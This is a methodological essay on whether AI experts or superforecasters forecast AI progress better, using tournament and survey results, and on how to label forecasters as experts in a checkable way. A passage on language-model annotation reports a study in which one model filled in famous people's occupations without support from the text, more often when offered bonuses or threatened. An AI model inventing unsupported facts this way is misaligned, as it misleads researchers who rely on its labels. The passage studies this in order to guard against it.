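Some traits do predict accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope found that effort, confidence and ability shown on other questions all helped predict it. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that in the geopolitical tournaments where superforecasters got their name, intelligence and time spent deliberating both correlated with accuracy, though neither was the dominant factor. Someone compiling a dataset can't find these traits in a forecaster's CV, except for a record of past forecasts.

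*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says in its summary of this literature that even subject experts often forecast poorly in their own area. It adds that superforecasters' skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another. Both points matter for AI, and a 2022 tournament offers some evidence on each.

### How the 2022 tournament chose its experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its superforecasters had forecast accurately in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. Two analysts independently categorised applicants by their publication records and work history to identify the experts, and a third person settled disagreements after a group discussion. A reader quotes this procedure from the tournament's report in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential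 Risks”*.

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses these two figures. Among the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate change. The organisers counted people as domain experts only on questions in their own field, so an AI researcher was a domain expert on benchmark scores but not on nuclear weapons.

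The two groups differed in more than knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also much more likely to drop out. Another commenter on the announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which would leave about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. If the experts who left were worse forecasters than those who stayed, the results would overstate how accurate experts are in general.

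### Accuracy on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three of them concerned AI benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

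| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the other group did. This is the most direct evidence available that an expert label, applied with some care, can identify people who forecast AI progress better.

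The experts may have known more, or they may just have expected more change. Expecting more change made them less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

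The climate experts were a separate group from the AI experts, but in each field the people who worked on a technology expected faster progress in it than the superforecasters did. The AI experts could have forecast more accurately partly because AI happened to be the technology that advanced quickly, a possibility that a test on AI alone would not have revealed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the differences were not statistically significant.

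Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap may reflect effort as well as ability, since the tournament's participants competed for prizes and had months to research their answers and discuss them in teams.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the difference between the least and most accurate groups.

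Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Cautious forecasts score well on such questions, however much the forecaster knows about the subject. Experts could therefore still have a real advantage on AI questions, where cautious forecasts did badly, despite the overall tie.

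### Few questions, and related ones

Luck matters a lot when so few questions have answers. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to other people, and explains that assessing it over many questions reduces the role of luck. Researchers usually measure accuracy with a rule such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

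For example, suppose every question has a 70% chance of resolving yes. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 55%. After 38 independent questions, the second forecaster will have the better Brier score about 14% of the time, despite being worse. After four questions, this will happen about 35% of the time.

The four AI questions were not independent, either. All of them depended heavily on how fast language models improved after 2022, so a forecaster who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong. Each outcome was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the questions were unrelated, we could multiply the four ratios, which would make the combined results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. If a single surprise decided all four, together they provide little more evidence than one question,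 a factor of perhaps two to four. The right figure is somewhere in between, probably nearer the low end.

### What LEAP adds

LEAP's regular surveys should eventually provide many more questions whose answers are known. One early result is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, so AI reached the score predicted for 2030 years early.

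The surprise was smaller than it looks from the percentages. As a commenter on those results pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. Four earlier models had together solved three of the problems, each solving at most one. The experts did underestimate progress, but one benchmark this small can't show by how much.

We also can't tell from that question whether the label helped. The top quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030, so some people on the panel expected much faster progress than the median expert. At the time, the Forecasting Research Institute still hoped to identify the most accurate forecasters and see what they believed about other topics.

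The next test is already under way. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about the benchmark run by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a software task AI can complete. METR rates each task by the time a human expert needs for it. These are the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June:

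| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed at 80% of tasks that take eight hours or more? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| What length of task will AI complete with 80% success by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

When the survey opened, the longest such task took 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was thus too low before the survey closed. If another model beats Mythos by more than 24 minutes by December, the other two medians will be too low as well. The question won't separate experts from superforecasters, because their medians are only six minutes apart.

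The eight-hour question could show which group forecasts better. Going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Even if the task length doubled only once a year, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, which is earlier than all three groups' median dates and about a decade before the public's. The public's forecast already looks much too late. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, the superforecasters will have been closer than the experts.

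This would reverse the pattern from 2022, when superforecasters were the slower group on AI. The superforecasters have also changed their minds more than the experts over the past year. LEAP asks its members to rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap.

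The superforecasters moved towards what the experts already thought, which is mild evidence that the experts had been better informed. This shift also means a finding about how superforecasters view AI can go out of date within a year.

### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

Readers mostly want to know whom to believe about dates decades away. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. The definition required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic video game. Only nine AI specialists answered that question, and their median was also 2046. The superforecasters' typical 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120 and the AI specialists' from 2029 to 2100, so a system that met the definition in the early 2030s would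 fall within the specialists' range but outside the superforecasters'.

Participants' accuracy on short-run questions did not indicate whose long-range judgements to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. Correlations between that accuracy and estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the most accurate participants would hardly have changed the tournament's long-run forecasts.

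This shows only that the forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions disagreed with one another about the long run, much as everyone else did. It doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, because nobody yet knows which long-range forecasts were right. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years.

Another obstacle is that people who disagree about the distant future may agree about the next few years. A commenter on the tournament's announcement quotes the tournament's report as finding surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both groups give an event a 30% chance, its occurrence is no evidence for either, so the question can't help settle their long-range dispute.

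As a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of reliability on long-range questions. People could be good at this just because they know what other forecasters think, so for now the result only weakly supports the lower estimates.

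Consistency offers a check that doesn't require waiting. After the tournament, the organisers asked for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. They also asked for the chance of growth that fast by 2100. The second probability can't sensibly be lower than the first, because it covers the same years and 30 more. These are the medians from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

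| Group | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

Some people in every group must have contradicted themselves, because a group's medians would have been consistent if all its members had answered consistently. The AI experts' medians were the furthest apart, although only 23 of them answered. Their greater knowledge of AI evidently didn't prevent them from giving long-range probabilities that can't all be right.

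More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts, of whom only five answered, gave it 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the result will be almost no evidence about which group forecasts better, because the superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and the experts 91%.

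## How can forecasters be labelled so that others can check the result?

Researchers can learn whether experts forecast better only if other people can check which forecasters the researchers counted as experts. Labels are checkable if a stranger, using the published rule and the listed sources, would give nearly everyone in the dataset the same label. Much of the work of making labels checkable comes before anyone reads a prediction.

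### Write the rule first

The compiler should first write down the question that the forecasts answer, what makes someone an expert on it, and the date the definition applies to. For example, an expert on when human-level AI will arrive could be anyone who published a paper at a leading AI conference in the three years before making the prediction, with the conferences listed by name. Readers who think this definition is poor can still check who meets it.

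Posting a dated copy of the definition protects the compiler as well as the reader, because someone who has already seen the predictions can unintentionally favour the definition that gives the more interesting result. In the MIRI data, moving 13 AGI researchers from one group to the other reversed which group expected AI sooner.

The dataset should also store facts about each forecaster instead of a verdict. This record is for the hypothetical lecturer whom an AI company hired five years after her 2016 prediction:

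| Attribute | On the date of the prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Lecturer | Archived staff page, 2016 |
| Employer | University | Archived staff page, 2016 |
| Field | Machine learning | Her list of publications |
| Publications | Two papers at leading AI conferences, 2013–2015 | Conference proceedings |
| Forecasting record | None found | Search of three forecasting platforms |

A formula in the spreadsheet can derive the label from the facts recorded about each forecaster. The same person may be an expert under a rule based on publications but not under one that requires a job at an AI company. A reader who prefers another rule can change the formula without researching anyone again.

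Few rules cover every case, so the compiler should also publish a log of exceptions. Murphy and colleagues disclose that they invited 57 economists from one of LEAP's lists instead of the intended 50 because of a clerical error. They also searched for economics events by keyword, but went by the meaning of an event's name when it conflicted with the keywords. Readers can easily allow for the seven extra economists, but the keyword search is harder to repeat because someone else might judge some of the names differently.

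### Two coders who cannot see the predictions

Two people should look up the attributes separately, working from a list that contains only the forecasters' names and the dates they made their predictions. If coders can see what was predicted, their opinion of it may sway a borderline decision and make labelling errors depend on the prediction.

Hiding the predictions from coders works less well for famous forecasters, since a coder who looks up Ray Kurzweil probably already knows that he expects AI soon. Most attributes leave little room for bias because they are simple matters of fact, such as whether a paper is in the conference proceedings. Where the rule calls for judgement, such as whether a job is technical, a third person can give the coders the job description without the forecaster's name.

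The compiler should then report how often the coders agreed. Suppose they label 100 people:

| | Coder B: expert | Coder B: non-expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: expert | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Coder A: non-expert | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 people, but coders who assigned labels at random would also agree on some. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

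Each coder called 60 people experts. If each had picked 60 people at random, both would have said "expert" for 36% of people (0.6 × 0.6) and "non-expert" for 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so chance agreement is 52%. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains kappa as the proportion of joint judgements on which coders agree after excluding chance agreement. Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

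On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify broken shoulders, uses the scale but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. Estimating the coders' accuracy may be more helpful. If two coders are equally accurate, label experts and non-experts equally well, and make their mistakes independently, 80% agreement implies that each is right about 89% of the time.

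Kappa also depends on how rare experts are. If the coders had agreed on 5 experts and 75 non-experts, again with 10 disagreements each way, they would still have agreed on 80 people, but kappa would be only 0.22. *Assessing human–nature connection*, which tests a tool for auditing wetland sites, reports both measures because critics say that percentage agreement overstates reliability and kappa understates it. A compiler can publish the full two-by-two table so that readers can calculate either measure.

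Two coders can agree closely and both be wrong. If both had mistaken the MIRI spreadsheet's "expert authority" column for an expert label, they would have agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Language models trained on similar text may also share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) sorted forecasting questions from Metaculus into seven topics using two classifications by language models. Their kappa of 0.836 shows that the classifications were consistent, but not that they were correct.

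### Uncertain labels and repeated forecasters

Coders need an "uncertain" category, because forcing a choice turns missing information into hidden errors. The compiler can then show how much the uncertain cases affect the result. Suppose 40 experts predict 2045 on average, 40 non-experts predict 2055, and 20 people whose status is uncertain predict 2035. The gap is 10 years without the uncertain group, about 13 years if they all count as experts, and about 3 years if they all count as non-experts. The experts' dates are therefore probably earlier, but the size of the gap depends on how the uncertain group is classified.

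A dataset should count people and predictions separately. AI Impacts found five people on both sides of the MIRI split. An identifier for each person in the spreadsheet would have made this overlap obvious. Prolific forecasters can dominate an average. If nine experts each predict AI in 2060 once, and a tenth predicts 2030 nine times, the average across predictions is 2045, but the average across experts is 2057. The compiler can avoid this by using one prediction per person, such as the latest, or by giving each person equal weight.

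### Three rules applied to six forecasters

Which of the six hypothetical forecasters described earlier count as experts depends on the rule. Under the employer rule, an expert is anyone who works for a company that develops large AI models. Under the publication rule, an expert is anyone who has published at a leading AI conference in the past three years. Under the forecasting rule, an expert is anyone who ranks among the most accurate tenth of participants across at least 50 resolved questions.

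In this example, the medical-imaging researcher has a recent conference paper, and the person with the strong forecasting record works outside AI. The chief executive's name is also on a recent paper, but the name is common and the compiler can't tell whether the chief executive wrote it. The predicted dates are invented.

| Forecaster | Predicts | Employer rule | Publication rule | Forecasting rule |
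|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at a leading AI laboratory | 2032 | Expert | Non-expert | Non-expert |
| Researcher in medical imaging | 2055 | Non-expert | Expert | Non-expert |
| Growth economist | 2060 | Non-expert | Non-expert | Non-expert |
| Chief executive of an AI laboratory | 2029 | Expert | Uncertain | Non-expert |
| Independent theorist of general AI | 2035 | Non-expert | Non-expert | Non-expert |
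| Forecaster with a strong record | 2045 | Non-expert | Non-expert | Expert |
| Experts' average compared with non-experts' | | 18 years earlier | 12 years later | 3 years later |

Four of the six forecasters change label depending on the rule, and none is an expert under all three rules. Experts expect AI much sooner than non-experts under the employer rule and later under the other two. Six people are far too few to support any conclusion about experts, but a compiler can add the same bottom row to a dataset of any size.

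The rules also agree that the theorist and the economist are non-experts. Both labels are doubtful, because the theorist knows the question well and the economist would be an expert on a question about wages. Agreement between rules supports a label only if at least one of the rules measures knowledge of the question.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody has a track record on AGI itself. Anyone who compiles a dataset using the forecasting rule should therefore also say what the 50 questions were about.

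### Correcting an estimate with an audit

A compiler who can't research everyone thoroughly can audit a random sample from each labelled group. Suppose a dataset labels 500 forecasters as experts and 500 as non-experts, and the average predicted date is 8 years earlier in the group labelled expert. An auditor investigates 100 people from each group closely and confirms 85 of the expert labels and 75 of the non-expert labels.

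These shares are the p and q of the attenuation factor, which is 0.85 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.6. Dividing the observed gap of 8 years by 0.6 gives an estimated true gap of about 13 years. The audit sample adds uncertainty. With 100 people from each group, the 95% range for the factor is about 0.49 to 0.71, so the true gap could be from 11 to 16 years, even if the observed gap were exact. With 20 from each group, the range would be 9 to 23 years.

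Dividing by the factor works only if the errors are non-differential, and the auditor can look for signs that they aren't. The audit found 25 experts that the compiler had labelled non-experts. Suppose they predicted 2030 on average, while the 85 correctly labelled experts predicted 2046 and the true non-experts predicted 2066, whatever their label. The group labelled experts would then average 2049 and the group labelled non-experts 2057, the same 8-year gap. But the true average for experts would be about 2042, so the true gap would be about 24 years, not the 13 that dividing by the factor gives.

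The auditor can calculate the 24 years directly by grouping the audited people by their true status and averaging the dates in each group. If the labelled groups differed in size, the auditor would need to weight the two samples in proportion to those sizes. This method allows for errors that depend on the prediction, but it is less precise because it uses the dates of only 200 people. It also requires checking both labelled groups, because an audit of the labelled experts alone would have missed all 25 people who caused the problem.

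### Labels from language models

People can label a dataset the size of the MIRI collection entirely by hand. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) recommends trying manual labelling before automating anything. Language models become attractive when there are 20,000 conference authors or a steady stream of social media posts to label.

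Automated labels can bias an analysis even when they are highly accurate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues examined Perspective, Google's tool for detecting toxic comments, on 448,000 news comments that people had also labelled. The tool was 92% accurate, but it more often mislabelled comments as toxic when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. An analysis using the tool's labels found a small negative relationship between a comment's likes and its toxicity, but an analysis using the human labels did not. In one of their simulations, labelling errors related to the outcome reversed the direction of the estimated effect.

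TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend using a hand-labelled sample to test whether labelling errors are related to other variables, correcting for those errors, and publishing both the corrected and uncorrected results. Only one of the 48 studies they reviewed made any correction.

Language models can also fill gaps in a text with what they learned about famous people in training. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short invented texts about people who shared names with 995 public figures. When a text contradicted facts about the famous person, none of the models substituted the famous person's details. When a text gave no occupation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash said they couldn't determine it, but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17% of the time. It never supplied an occupation for invented names.

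Of the details that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without support from the text, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have found almost no errors. But even a correct occupation, if supplied this way, has no source or date. Given a 2012 statement by someone who now runs an AI company, a model might record the person's current job rather than the one they had in 2012. It would also fill in missing occupations mainly for famous forecasters, leaving obscure ones marked "uncertain".

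Wang and Song found that offering a bonus for definite answers raised the rate from 17% to 29%, and threatening to remove inaccurate annotators raised it to 26%. Hiding the names reduced it to zero, as did a reminder that the person in the text was not the famous one. That reminder would be false in a prediction dataset, where "Ray Kurzweil" does refer to the famous person. A compiler should instead give the model the dated attributes without the name, and accept "uncertain" as an answer.

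The model also needs the full definition. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, reviewed 27 papers from leading journals that used language models for 50 measurement tasks. In 29 of the tasks, researchers referred to the concept they were measuring with only a word or short phrase. Eight tasks had no reported validation, and one hand-labelled sample covered only 50 of 68,000 posts. Asking a model "Is this person an AI expert?" and checking a handful of the answers would likewise leave the concept undefined and the labels largely unvalidated.

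*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) advises keeping the hand-labelled cases out of the prompt, because a model that has seen the answers will look more accurate than it is. It also recommends drawing these cases from every subgroup that the analysis will compare. A comparison of predictions from before and after 2000, for example, would need enough hand-labelled cases from each period.

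A method called design-based supervised learning combines the two sources of labels. Suppose a model gives a forecaster a score of 0.8 for being an expert, and the compiler sends a random tenth of all forecasters to a human coder. In a simple version of the method, forecasters whom the coder doesn't check keep their score, while those who are checked get a corrected one:

corrected score = model's score + (coder's label − model's score) ÷ chance of a check

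The coder labels an expert 1 and a non-expert 0. Suppose the model gives a non-expert a score of 0.8, and the coder has a 0.1 chance of checking that person. If the coder checks them, their corrected score is 0.8 + (0 − 0.8) ÷ 0.1, or −7.2. Otherwise, it stays at 0.8. A score of −7.2 makes no sense for one person, but the average over many such people is 0.1 × (−7.2) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, which is the correct label for a non-expert. To estimate the experts' average date, the compiler multiplies each person's predicted date by their corrected score, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the corrected scores. With enough people, this gives the right answer even if the model's errors depend on the predictions.

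Design-based supervised learning requires the human coders to be right. Chew and Williams (2026) relax this requirement in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Two coders label a random sample, and an adjudicator rules on part of it. Cases where the coders disagree can be more likely to go to the adjudicator, but cases where they agree must also have some chance, since both coders may be wrong. In tests, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, provided the coders' labels were informative.

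Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Statistical corrections for labelling errors reduced false discoveries to the expected rate, but increased the share of real effects that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without a correction. Newer models may do better, but a compiler who has carefully checked 100 forecasters should at least report separate results for them.

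### What the procedure costs

The main drawback is the time this takes. If each coder spends 15 minutes on each person, two coders need about 48 hours in total for 95 forecasters, which is manageable for a small project. For 20,000 conference authors, they would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Auditing 200 of those authors at the same speed would take 100 hours.

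Publishing the evidence behind a label can compromise a forecaster's privacy. A row describing a chief scientist who first published in 1989 and has 40,000 citations may identify a survey respondent even without a name. People who made their predictions in public have less reason to object to a record of their job, but may reasonably object to a table listing their connections to a social movement. Murphy and colleagues report ties to effective altruism only as percentages of each group. A compiler could publish broad categories for sensitive attributes and let an outside auditor see the full records in confidence.

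Publishing several rules also gives people more chances to find the result they want. With three independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will be significant by chance about 14% of the time. The risk is somewhat lower if the rules overlap, but a choice of models and prompts adds to it. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect by selecting among the models and rewording the prompt a few times. They recommend registering the settings in advance and reporting every combination tested. The same approach suits expert labels, with the compiler naming one main rule before seeing the predictions and then publishing the results under all the rules.

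### Should datasets drop the label?

If a dataset already records each forecaster's role, employer, field, publications and forecasting record, it may not need an expert column. Readers could compare engineers with academics, or check whether predicted dates vary with years of experience, without deciding who is an expert. An expert column is also easy to quote without its definition, and it gives each person the same label for every question, whether about benchmarks or wages.

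The label has practical uses. Survey organisers have to make a yes-or-no choice about whom to invite. Splitting a small dataset by every attribute leaves some groups too small to compare reliably, such as the six futurists in the MIRI data. Combining groups can be harmless when they mostly agree, as LEAP's four categories do. If compilers don't provide a label, journalists will probably supply their own, without a rule that anyone can check.

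On balance, compilers should stop entering the label by hand. They should derive it from the attributes when a question requires it, and print the rule beside the result. If the main rule and its alternatives give similar answers, a comparison of experts with non-experts is a fair summary. If they give opposite answers, as they did for the six forecasters, the compiler should report the separate groups and leave out the two-way comparison.
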